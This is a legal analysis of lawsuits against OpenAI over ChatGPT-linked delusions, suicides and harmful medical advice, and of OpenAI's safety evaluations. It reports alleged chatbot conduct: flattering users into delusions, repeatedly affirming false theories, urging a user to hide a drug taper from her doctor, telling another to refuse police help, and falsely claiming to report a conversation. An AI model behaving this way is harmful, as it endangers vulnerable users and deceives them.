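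Courts can also act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she believed her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep it blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A suit for damages has to wait until an injury has happened, though in both cases the plaintiff's strongest argument is the prospect of violence.

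### The three areas OpenAI chose to measure

OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, on October 3, 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) describes the work behind it. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians wrote example answers, rated replies or advised on the approach. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, trained the model on them, and measured how often it followed them.

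The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, which is OpenAI's term for attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In one of the company's examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model's reply thanks them, explains that it is there to add to what people offer and not to replace them, and includes a question about what makes talking to it easier.

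OpenAI estimated how common each problem was and measured the update in three ways. Clinicians compared the new model's replies with those of an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI used an automated test to compare the new version of GPT-5 with the August version. It then estimated how much less often replies in real conversations fell short of its guides.

| Area | Users showing signs in a given week | Reduction in undesired replies, judged by clinicians | Automated score, August version | Automated score, October version | Reduction in real conversations |
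|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% | 97% | about 80% |

Among a million weekly users, these rates would mean about 700 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1,500 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1,500 who seem unusually attached to ChatGPT, with some people in more than one group. The estimates are rough because a system that looks for something this rare will flag many people by mistake, and a small change in the definition can change the count a lot. The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many of those who showed signs of a problem while using it probably had the problem before.

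OpenAI said it started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental health emergencies and their symptoms tend to be intense and serious. Depression is also common, but the company said its work on suicide and self-harm was already addressing depression's "most acute presentation". Clinicians it consulted endorsed these priorities.

This is reasonable triage, but it means the tests cover depression mainly when the user might die. The woman with the false cancer diagnosis was severely depressed for eight months without being suicidal, psychotic or attached to her chatbot, so she would appear in none of the three areas. Liability would produce the same gap, though the gap also has a more innocent explanation. It is much harder to say which replies to someone who is just very sad are bad enough to count as failures than to say what a model should avoid telling someone who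 is planning suicide or believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, which is fairly clear.

### Why the scores are not rates of harm

The automated score is the percentage of test replies that a grading model rates as acceptable under OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls this measure "not_unsafe". A system card is a developer's published document about a model's safety. The October version scored 92% for psychosis and mania, so the grading model rated about 8% of its replies to these particular conversations as unacceptable. The score doesn't measure what share of users with psychosis got a bad reply or how many of them came to harm.

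OpenAI deliberately built the test conversations around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Choosing cases this way also tends to exaggerate improvement. Suppose a model gives a bad reply one time in ten, purely at random, and its developer builds a test from 100 conversations that went wrong. The model's original replies score zero, but if the developer runs the unchanged model again, it scores about 90. Real failures are much less random, so the effect on OpenAI's scores is surely smaller, but it could partly explain why the August version scored only 27%.

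The larger rise in the score for emotional reliance, 47 points compared with 14 for self-harm, doesn't show that OpenAI worked harder on attachment. The tests for emotional reliance and mental health were new, and OpenAI ran them on the August version only afterwards. It already had tests for self-harm, and a developer that has been working on a problem for years has less room to improve. In the addendum, the August version scored 87% on conversations where users express an intent to harm themselves and 81% on requests for self-harm instructions. The October version scored 93% and 89%.

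The clinicians' ratings are a useful check on the automated grader, but clinicians agreed with each other about whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. They also compared the replies with GPT-4o's, so some of the improvement they saw may have come with the first version of GPT-5 in August. The estimates from real conversations come closest to what users experienced, but they count replies that departed from OpenAI's guides and don't measure what happened to the people who read them.

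A lower rate of bad replies should still mean less harm if the guides are good. But these figures don't measure how much less, because a reply that names a hotline in the wrong tone and a reply that encourages suicide could each count as one failure.

### Warnings that carry over between conversations

In the August 2025 post, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards worked less reliably in long conversations. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules. In October the company reported over 95% reliability on a new set of long test conversations. But a user could mention suicide in one chat and make an ordinary-looking request in a new chat the next day, where the model might have no record of the earlier mention.

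OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) introduces "safety summaries" to deal with this. A separate model writes a short factual note when a conversation contains a serious warning sign. The system keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when relevant to a serious safety concern. If the user later asks something that looks harmless on its own, ChatGPT can take the warning into account and may refuse to give details or try to calm the situation.

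The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In tests spanning several conversations, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases of harm to others. In long single conversations, where the company had also changed its training, they rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and 16% in cases of harm to others. These look like relative gains, which are hard to interpret without the starting point, because a 50% gain could mean a rise from 40 safe replies in a hundred to 60, or from 60 to 90.

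In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is a little worrying, because a false note that someone has threatened violence could affect how ChatGPT treats that person in later chats. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

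Mathias Habib's case shows why such a system might help. By his father's account, Habib had suicidal thoughts in late March and about four weeks later asked to schedule posts for after his death. OpenAI announced the summaries 22 days after that request. They might have linked the request to his earlier suicidal thoughts, though the request should have been enough of a warning by itself.

OpenAI extended this work in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026. One set of tests uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which the model has to infer the user's intent from the whole exchange because no single message reveals it. OpenAI ran these tests with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. It reports significant gains on every set. On broader tests, which use difficult examples from real conversations,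 Astra matched or outperformed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all safety categories.

Separate tests for users under 18 cover six areas: self-harm, sexual content, gore, eating disorders, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods or dangerous activities. Astra improved in all six, with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted goods or dangerous activities. OpenAI also trained Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with minors or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Megan Garcia complained of similar behavior in Character.AI's characters. Under the looser rule for adults, the model shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependent relationships.

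### Did the lawsuits come first?

The dates partly support the idea that lawsuits drove the changes, but several important pieces of work came before the suits against OpenAI.

| Date | Lawsuits and attacks | OpenAI's safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | | Trains models not to give self-harm instructions |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue | Launches GPT-5, reporting less emotional reliance; publishes its crisis policies |
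| October 2025 | | Adds tests for emotional reliance, psychosis and mania |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits, four over deaths | |
| February 2026 | Tumbler Ridge shooting | |
| May 2026 | | Announces safety summaries for self-harm and harm to others |
| August 2026 | Florida State survivor sues | |
| September 2026 | | Reports tests for hidden signs of self-harm and violence |

OpenAI was training its models on self-harm more than two years before the Raines sued, and well before Garcia sued. The company may have expected lawsuits even then, but it would have had reason to stop a chatbot from explaining how to commit suicide without them. Its work on attachment and mental health emergencies must also have begun before the Raine suit. Retraining a model takes more than a day, and in a post published the day of the suit, OpenAI said that it was already working on both and that GPT-5 had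 made progress.

The deaths clearly changed the timing of the announcement. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to speak sooner. The pressure could have come from lawyers, the press or employees upset by what had happened.

OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance are the best evidence that developers don't test only for harms that lead to damages. A lonely adult who gives up his friends for ChatGPT has almost no tort claim, yet OpenAI tests for replies that encourage this. A developer worried only about wrongful death suits would have some reason to discourage attachment early, since attachment can end in a death, as Garcia had been arguing since October 2024. But it would get more protection for its money by concentrating on attached users who also seemed suicidal. OpenAI's definition of emotional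 reliance is much wider than that and includes people who neglect their relationships or obligations without being in any danger.

OpenAI's treatment of psychosis is harder to interpret. Its tests cover isolated delusions, which may never lead to injury. But in the August post, its example of distress other than self-harm was a person who was a danger on the road because they hadn't slept for two nights, felt invincible and believed they could drive around the clock.

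Liability explains OpenAI's strongest interventions better than it explains the tests. Police referral requires a threat of serious physical harm to someone else, and safety summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and violence. Extending either calls for caution, because loneliness is no reason to call the police and keeping notes on users' loneliness would intrude on their privacy. Still, a record of earlier conversations would be especially useful for addressing attachment, which develops over weeks and many separate chats. OpenAI has named biology and cybersecurity as areas where it might try similar methods next.

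## Delusions without a death: suits over psychological injury alone

The three survivors who sued OpenAI in November 2025, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, allege that ChatGPT drew them into delusions that damaged their minds, careers and finances. Their suits are the closest real equivalent to the case of the woman who was depressed for eight months over a false diagnosis, because most of the harm they allege is neither death nor bodily injury. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling on whether OpenAI can be liable for this kind of harm.

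### What the survivors allege

Brooks, a 48-year-old from Ontario who founded a recruiting business, had no history of mental illness. His account, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., Amended Complaint* (2025), begins in May 2025, when he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. Over the next few weeks, ChatGPT praised his ideas about numbers as revolutionary, named them "chronoarithmics" and told him they could break the encryption that protects payments. He asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. He spent over 300 hours on it in 21 days, forgot to eat, and wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police to warn them. He stopped believing in his discoveries after describing them to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were true at close to zero.

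Madden, 32, worked at a technology company. According to *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by her lawyers at Tech Justice Law, ChatGPT convinced her that her friends were not real and that she was not human. It pushed her to quit her job, overdraw her bank account and max out her credit cards, and promised that "divine forces" would wipe out the debt. When the police came to her home, it advised her to refuse their help.

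Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, had used ChatGPT for two years before he began discussing physics with it in April 2025. He came to believe he had discovered how to travel faster than light. Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., Amended Complaint* (2025) describes 1,460 messages in 48 hours in late May. A few days later his mother took him to an emergency room. He left a psychiatric unit within a day, tried to open the door of a moving car on the way home, and squeezed his mother's neck during an argument. He says he had spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals by late August, though the dates in the complaint add up to somewhat fewer.

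| Plaintiff | Psychological harm | Physical harm or danger | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Delusions, then paranoia about surveillance | Missed meals, little sleep | Damage to his career and finances |
| Madden | Delusions, involuntary commitment | None in her lawyers' summary | Lost job, heavy debt |
| Irwin | Psychotic disorder, repeated hospital stays | Days without sleep, reactions to medication, the incident in the car | Lost home, probable need to retrain |

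All three plaintiffs bring the same five claims. Two are for product liability, over ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings, and two are for negligence on the same points. The fifth is under California's Unfair Competition Law, under which they seek refunds of their subscription fees and changes to ChatGPT. The lawyers evidently worked from a template, because Brooks's complaint mentions the loss of "her job and apartment" and ends with a request for judgment by "Allan Madden".

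Mariah Hill and Garrett Works sued in October 2026, on the same day as Mathias Habib's father. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that ChatGPT manipulated Hill and Works for several months, until they became psychotic. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works had wanted an authoritative source of information. Both are recovering. The announcement mentions physical and emotional harm for the three suits as a group, but doesn't detail either survivor's physical or financial losses. It also lists the claims for all three together, including product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy, and others that concern suicide or death. A survivor could use the privacy claim to seek compensation for distress without a physical injury, but only if OpenAI pried into or exposed something private.

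### Which routes to recovery are open

None of the three November plaintiffs sued for negligent or intentional infliction of emotional distress. Brooks's complaint refers to "the types of intentional torts at issue in this case" but doesn't include one. The plaintiffs seek compensation for their suffering through their product liability and negligence claims. Their lawyers may have wanted a jury to think about a defective product rather than hurt feelings. In any case, California treats negligent infliction of emotional distress as ordinary negligence, not a separate tort, and the court still has to find a duty of care that covers distress.

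Product liability might avoid that problem. Brooks argues that ordinary consumers wouldn't expect a chatbot to become a trusted confidant and then encourage them through a mental health crisis. But the type of harm matters in product liability too. The vegetarians in Ramakrishnan's New Jersey example lost that claim along with their negligence claim.

A court may also decide that ChatGPT isn't a product. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court held that social media platforms are not products under product liability law, but she let young users sue for negligence. Those users alleged self-harm and eating disorders as well as depression and anxiety. If the judge in the ChatGPT cases reasons the same way, the survivors will have to rely on negligence, and most of them have much less bodily harm to allege than those users did.

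California doesn't require a physical impact, so the Florida rule that would have hurt Sewell Setzer's case had he lived is not an obstacle. The zone of danger rule is of limited help to Irwin because it compensates people for distress that a danger causes. He was in danger when he tried to open the car door, but his delusions came first and caused that danger.

That rule better fits the case of the woman who persuaded a San Francisco judge to keep her ex-boyfriend's ChatGPT account blocked. In her complaint, quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), she says that his harassment gave her panic attacks and left her "in constant fear for her safety". She blames ChatGPT for feeding his delusions, and she fears violence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* lists her claims as negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair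 competition. She would still have to show that the danger was immediate.

California created the modern rule for bystanders in *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), which let a mother who saw a car kill her daughter sue for her distress although she had not been in danger herself. Since 1989 the state has required the relative to be present at the event that causes the injury and to know at the time that it is causing harm. A delusion that grows over weeks of private messages has no single event for a relative to witness. Irwin's mother, who isn't a plaintiff, watched her son pace and talk to himself at his birthday party, but she didn't know about the messages at the time. If her son hurt her when he squeezed her neck, she would have a stronger claim for her own physical injury.

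The survivors' best option is probably to show that they had a relationship with the defendant that involved their emotional well-being, as Terry Hedgepeth did with his clinic. California calls people who recover this way "direct victims". In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), a doctor wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis and asked her to have her husband tested. The marriage broke down, and the state supreme court let the husband sue over his distress. The court narrowed the idea in *Burgess v. Superior Court* (1992). The duty has to come from the law, from something the defendant took on, or from an existing relationship between the defendant and the plaintiff, and foreseeable distress alone is not enough.

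Irwin and Brooks allege facts that could support this argument, but they use them for unfair competition claims instead. They allege that ChatGPT practiced psychology without a license by using open-ended questions and "clinical empathy" to change how they felt. They also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that many people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a suit with a similar theory. If ChatGPT was acting as a therapist, its developer arguably should owe some of a therapist's duties.

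OpenAI can answer that it never agreed to treat anyone, and that copying a therapist's manner doesn't create a patient. How well that answer works depends on the plaintiff:

- Irwin has a fairly strong case. ChatGPT's stored notes about him recorded "a severe emotional low" after a breakup and mentioned that he was looking for "mental validation", so it had personal information about his state of mind and used it in later replies.
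- Brooks started with mathematics, which makes the comparison with therapy harder. But he also asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy." That is an assessment of his mental health, even if a poor one.
- Madden was getting spiritual and financial guidance. If the court sees a seller and a customer, she has the same problem as the vegetarians.
- Hill could try an analogy with older cases in which grieving families sued morticians for mishandling a body. Courts made that exception because carelessness toward the bereaved is so likely to cause serious distress. The analogy is a stretch, since nobody hired ChatGPT to care for the dead.
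- Works wanted reliable information, which by itself is probably the weakest basis for a duty over distress.

Intentional infliction of emotional distress is the remaining possibility. California allows this claim over words alone, and recklessness can be enough. But the defendant must usually have directed its conduct at the plaintiff, or at least have known that the plaintiff was there. Releasing a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people wasn't aimed at Brooks. Paul Hebert sued OpenAI in May 2026. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reports that his suit does include claims for emotional distress, and that he alleges OpenAI failed to respond to four suicide notifications in 2025. If that is true, OpenAI had the chance to learn about him in particular, which may help him meet the requirement.

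### Hospital stays, self-harm and diagnoses

Self-harm changes the legal position most clearly. Michael Lines survived a suicide attempt by overdose, and Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes ChatGPT as telling him that day, "This is your moment to step out". Because an overdose injures the body, Lines can argue that OpenAI owed him the general duty to avoid physical harm, and he can seek damages for the mental suffering that resulted from the injury. He still has to prove causation, and OpenAI may argue that the attempt was his own act. He also claims that OpenAI carelessly carried out a protective task it had taken on. Someone who had the same conversations and felt the same despair but did not overdose would have a much weaker case.

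A psychiatric hospital stay doesn't have that effect by itself. Irwin's weeks in the hospital are good evidence that his distress was serious, and they led to medical bills, but the doctors were treating his mind. A diagnosis doesn't have that effect by itself either, and Hedgepeth, who had severe depression, still needed an exception. Involuntary commitment is also a loss of liberty, but Ramakrishnan notes that courts have mostly refused to recognize a duty not to carelessly cause someone's false imprisonment.

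Irwin's reactions to medication may be his best claim to a physical injury, since the drugs affected his body and were treating an illness that he blames on ChatGPT. OpenAI could still be liable only for the reactions and not for the psychosis, because damages for mental suffering normally follow from a physical injury, and here the mental illness came first.

Mobley (2026), in *The Six Harms Doctrine*, proposes another way to get past the distinction between physical and emotional harm. He defines six legal injuries from chatbots that simulate emotion. Five are psychological, and the sixth is measurable change to the brain, which he classes as physical and would prove with brain scans. The proposal shows how much plaintiffs could gain from having an injury classed as physical. But learning a language also changes the brain, so a court would need some way to tell injury from ordinary experience.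 Few users will have had a scan before they first used ChatGPT, and without one it is hard to show that anything changed. If courts did accept such evidence freely, the distinction would largely disappear, and it would be more honest for them to abolish it openly.

### Ramakrishnan's duty and the grief over GPT-4o

In Ramakrishnan's main example of distress without a remedy, a developer carelessly releases a model that has sexual conversations with a child, who suffers severe emotional distress. He thinks this may already have happened many times. The child would have no remedy under existing negligence law, having not watched a relative die, never been in physical danger and been at most a customer. If judges treat chatbots as products, product liability might help, because the model's behavior violates what people reasonably expect of a safe product. But it would not cover a model that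 reached the child without a commercial sale, such as one anyone can download for free.

His proposed duty, which judges a model's behavior as if it were a human's, would close this gap. An adult who sent a child the same messages could be liable for intentional infliction of emotional distress, so the developer would have to take reasonable care not to release a model that sends them. The child would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted to cause harm.

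He gives several reasons why judges could adopt this without waiting for a legislature. Many developers have publicly promised governments to guard against such behavior. The developer also made the model, which is a closer connection than an employer has with an employee. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let victims of a fraud sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who had defrauded them. The bank knew or should have known he was a risk.

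The proposal works well for the child but less well for people with delusions. If a person told Brooks 50 times that his theory was real while knowing it was nonsense, a jury might well find that outrageous. A friend who got carried away by the same excitement would commit no tort, and it isn't obvious which ChatGPT resembles. Madden could say that a human who promised divine debt relief would be a fraud, but Ramakrishnan's duty for fraud keeps the usual requirement that the victim's reliance be reasonable, which is harder to meet the more deluded the plaintiff was. Ramakrishnan leaves open whether the duty should extend further.

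He also suggests a broader version, in which developers must take care not to cause emotional or economic injury by releasing a model that violates clear safety expectations. This would fit Brooks's case much better, because someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot for a reality check can fairly expect to get one.

Ramakrishnan thinks a general duty to avoid causing distress would be too broad, because users could sue over the retirement of a model. His example is OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025, which some users grieved as if a person had died. One wrote that its successor, GPT-5, was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", and another described GPT-4o as "my partner, my safe place, my soul". OpenAI brought the model back after the outcry.

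The example supports his argument more strongly than he suggests, because GPT-4o is also the model that Brooks, Madden and Irwin blame for their delusions. Irwin also complains that OpenAI kept it available. A general duty to avoid causing distress could expose the company to suits from some users for keeping GPT-4o and from others for removing it. Developers might respond by never withdrawing a model that people had grown attached to, even a dangerous one.

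Still, a duty of care only requires reasonable behavior. Withdrawing a risky model with some notice would usually be reasonable, so OpenAI ought to win most of the grief cases. But a jury often decides what was reasonable, after years of expensive litigation, while a judge can dismiss a case for lack of duty at the start. Courts could limit the duty to what a model writes and exclude the decision to retire it. That would answer the GPT-4o objection, but the duty would still be very wide, since an accurate answer about a prognosis or a failing marriage can cause severe distress.

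### Did ChatGPT cause the delusions?

Each survivor also has to prove that ChatGPT caused the illness. The chat logs are unusually good records of what it wrote, but they don't establish causation. Irwin's 1,460 messages in two days could have driven his mania or been a symptom of it, because people in a manic state sleep little and often write a lot. In June 2025, a psychiatrist diagnosed him with brief psychotic disorder, "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". That is better evidence than the timing alone, though the psychiatrist presumably relied on what Irwin and his family described.

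The complaint says that he was away from ChatGPT for about two months during his treatment. He relapsed within that period, returning to the hospital in late June believing that he was a computer. ChatGPT could still have triggered the illness, since a psychosis can continue after its trigger is gone, but this relapse shows that conversations with ChatGPT were not sustaining every episode.

Brooks's case allows a rough comparison between two chatbots. ChatGPT had endorsed his discoveries for weeks, and he stopped believing in them after Gemini rejected them. This suggests that his belief depended heavily on ChatGPT's replies. It also supports the design claim, since a competing chatbot gave a safer answer. But Gemini was responding to his account without weeks of enthusiastic conversation beforehand, so the length of the conversation may explain the different answers as much as the difference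 between the two products does.

ChatGPT's statements that it harmed users deserve almost no weight, because a model that agrees too readily with its users will also agree that it harmed them. Irwin attached to his complaint a "self-report" in which ChatGPT wrote that it was responsible for his crisis and would not do it again. Brooks got a similar statement and cites it in his complaint as a sign that OpenAI was aware of what was happening to him. But Brooks himself alleges that ChatGPT falsely told him it was reporting their conversation to OpenAI, which is a good reason to distrust what it writes about itself.

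Causation is even harder to prove for people who were already mentally ill. Another plaintiff in the coordinated cases, whom Futurism identifies as Jacquez, had been diagnosed with schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with severe changes of mood. He had been hospitalized three times for his mental health before he used ChatGPT. He says the last stay was in 2019 and that he managed the condition well for years afterward. A defendant who causes an injury is generally liable for all of it, even if the person's existing weakness made it worse. But California courts decide whether distress is serious enough to sue over by asking whether a normally constituted person could have coped with it. OpenAI could point out that most people who discuss physics or religion with ChatGPT don't become psychotic.

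Case histories like these also can't show how many delusions chatbots cause. Suppose that 30 in every 100,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year, and that a chatbot has 100 million adult users. Then 30,000 of those users would have a first episode each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would have discussed their beliefs with it. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who used it more and less, or follow users from before they became ill.

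Even a real effect could be hard to use in court. If the chatbot raised the rate from 30 to 40 in 100,000, it would cause 10,000 extra episodes a year among those users. But only a quarter of the users who became ill would have become ill because of it. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so on those figures alone they would all lose. They would need evidence specific to their own case, such as a log in which the chatbot introduced the delusion itself.

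OpenAI's test scores don't fill this gap because they rate replies, not their effect on users. A mildly flattering reply may strongly affect someone who is just starting to consider a delusional belief, even if a worse reply may change nothing for someone whose delusion is already fixed.

### Harms that leave a record

A complaint has to describe a particular injury, and some injuries are much easier to describe than others. Tech Justice Law Project says the November survivors suffered delusions as well as "involuntary commitment, professional reputation damage, and financial debt". Hospitals, employers or banks have records of most of these.

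Someone could spend two years convinced, with a chatbot's encouragement, that his neighbors are spying on him. He keeps his job, sees no doctor and stops talking to his friends. He may have suffered more in total than Brooks did in three weeks, but he has little to put in a legal complaint and may not know that anything is wrong. Lawyers will therefore hear mostly about crises, and so will anyone who learns about chatbot delusions from lawsuits.

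Legal rules only partly explain the focus on physical harm. The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over false claims of safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states' examples also concentrate on physical harm and on things that can lead to it, such as encouraging delusions. The states don't depend on the negligence rules for distress. They may have chosen these examples because they are the most serious, or because deaths and violence persuade judges and the public.

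The survivors' suits also came too late to explain OpenAI's first steps. After users complained, the company withdrew an especially flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, more than six months before the survivors sued. It published its tests for psychosis and mania ten days before the suits. Press coverage is a more plausible influence. The Wall Street Journal reported Irwin's story in July 2025, and his mother wrote to OpenAI the next day to ask for help with his treatment. She says the company was mainly interested in studying his case to improve its models.

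OpenAI's tests for isolated delusions cover more than the lawsuits do. But its safety summaries omit delusions, even though Brooks's and Irwin's beliefs grew over weeks.

The survivors' requests to the court also lean toward emergencies that a company can detect. They want OpenAI to alert emergency contacts when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs, although they also want design changes to reduce psychological dependency and clear warnings about it. An alert would probably have come late for Brooks, who at first sounded enthusiastic rather than ill. A developer could test for his problem without waiting for a crisis by having a model discuss a false theory at length with a simulated user, then checking whether the model still answers "Is this real?" as it would in a new conversation.

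## Wrong advice about medicine and wrong advice about money

Chatbots also harm people by giving confident wrong answers to ordinary questions. In 2026, several users or their families sued OpenAI over medical advice that they blame for deaths and injuries. Bad answers about taxes, contracts and investments can also cost people a lot of money, but suits against developers over that kind of advice are hard to find.

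### The suits over medical advice

Bowen Wan, 31, had epilepsy and took 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, a drug that prevents seizures. Amazon had told her it was eliminating her job, and she worried the drug would make her less fluent in interviews. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports her parents' allegation that a ChatGPT plan beginning on January 16, 2026 cut her dose to zero over about 25 days. They also allege that ChatGPT advised her not to mention the taper at a doctor's appointment on January 29, and that it praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died on or about February 12.

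Her parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on October 27. Their eight claims include negligence, product liability and wrongful death. They also argue that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The medical examiner classed the death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The lamotrigine level in her blood was about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's stated range, which is good evidence that she had followed the plan. The low level doesn't prove that the taper killed her, because people with epilepsy sometimes die this way while taking their medication. If her parents relied only on statistics, they would have to show that stopping the drug at least doubled her risk. That seems plausible for a drug meant to prevent seizures.

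OpenAI could point out that the schedule was not especially fast. The drug's official US label recommends withdrawing it over at least two weeks and cutting the dose by about half each week, and Wan's plan took longer. The alleged advice to hide the taper matters more than the schedule, because her doctor saw her two weeks before she died and might have stopped the taper or prescribed another drug. An OpenAI spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and noted that she had used an older version of ChatGPT. The company retired that version's model, GPT-4o, on February 13, the day after her probable death.

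Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, survived his illness. In Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he describes years of digestive and pelvic trouble that doctors had mostly dismissed. He started asking ChatGPT about his health in 2024, and at first it reminded him to see a doctor, but it did so less often as he used it more. When he began having dizzy spells in June 2025, ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate heart rate and blood pressure, and encouraged him to stay in his recliner. When he told it that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, ChatGPT replied that he was doing something "incredibly brave".

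On July 13, 2025, Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. Hours earlier, ChatGPT had told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". For several weeks afterwards he needed his family's help to walk, eat and dress.

He has two theories of causation. One is that ChatGPT's advice kept him immobile and the immobility caused the clots. The other is that the advice kept him away from doctors who would have found the clots in time. His own account weakens the first theory, because dizziness had already confined him to the recliner when ChatGPT told him he was right to stay there. His doctors also thought that smaller clots might have caused the earlier symptoms. If so, the clots may have caused his immobility rather than resulted from it. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) says the doctors blamed immobility "from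 following the chatbot's advice", but in the complaint they blame the immobility without linking it to the advice.

The possibility of earlier clots helps his second theory, since a scan in June might have found them. The main problem with that theory is that emergency medics examined him on June 8, after he became too dizzy to finish a sermon, and told him that he appeared stable. But the medics couldn't scan his lungs at the church, and he had five more weeks to see a doctor.

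OpenAI can also argue that Winters ignored good advice from people around him, including his wife, a registered nurse. In California, a plaintiff's own carelessness reduces the damages but doesn't defeat the claim. If a jury valued his losses at $2 million and found him 40% responsible, he would get $1.2 million. That sum could include compensation for the career and home he says he lost, because those losses followed from a physical injury.

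A third suit concerns Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died in May 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT recommended the drug combinations that killed him, as reported in PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). His parents and Winters both invoke a new California law that prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed human professional is giving the advice. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, after Nelson's death and Winters's embolism, so it is hard to see how a violation could have injured either of them. It was in force while Wan was reducing her dose, but a chatbot that sounds like a doctor may not be implying that a human doctor is giving the advice.

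Winters also falls back on California's older ban on practicing medicine without a license. He argues negligence per se, which would require OpenAI to prove it had been careful, though he would still have to prove that its advice caused his injury. OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

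### The mushroom book

American courts have been reluctant to impose liability for published advice, even when it leads to severe physical injury. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms they had picked using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, and a federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected all their claims.

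The court held that product liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of the books it publishes. The judges added that the "gentle tug of the First Amendment" would remind them of the social costs if they were tempted to create such a duty.

This is an important exception to the general duty to avoid physical injury. The readers were injured badly enough to need liver transplants, but they lost their case because the danger came from what they had read.

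This decision favors OpenAI in several ways, but OpenAI's position differs from Putnam's. Putnam had neither written nor edited the book. It had bought finished copies from a British publisher, and the court did not decide whether the authors could be liable. OpenAI trained the model that produced the advice. Also, every reader of a book gets the same text, while ChatGPT tailored its replies to Winters's laboratory results and a stored profile of his health.

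The court distinguished the mushroom book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A chatbot's dosing schedule with a date beside each dose is a lot like a compass, because the user is supposed to follow it directly, while its discussion of what might cause dizziness is closer to the book. Wan's parents seem to have an easier argument than Winters on this point, although much of what he followed was also a step-by-step plan.

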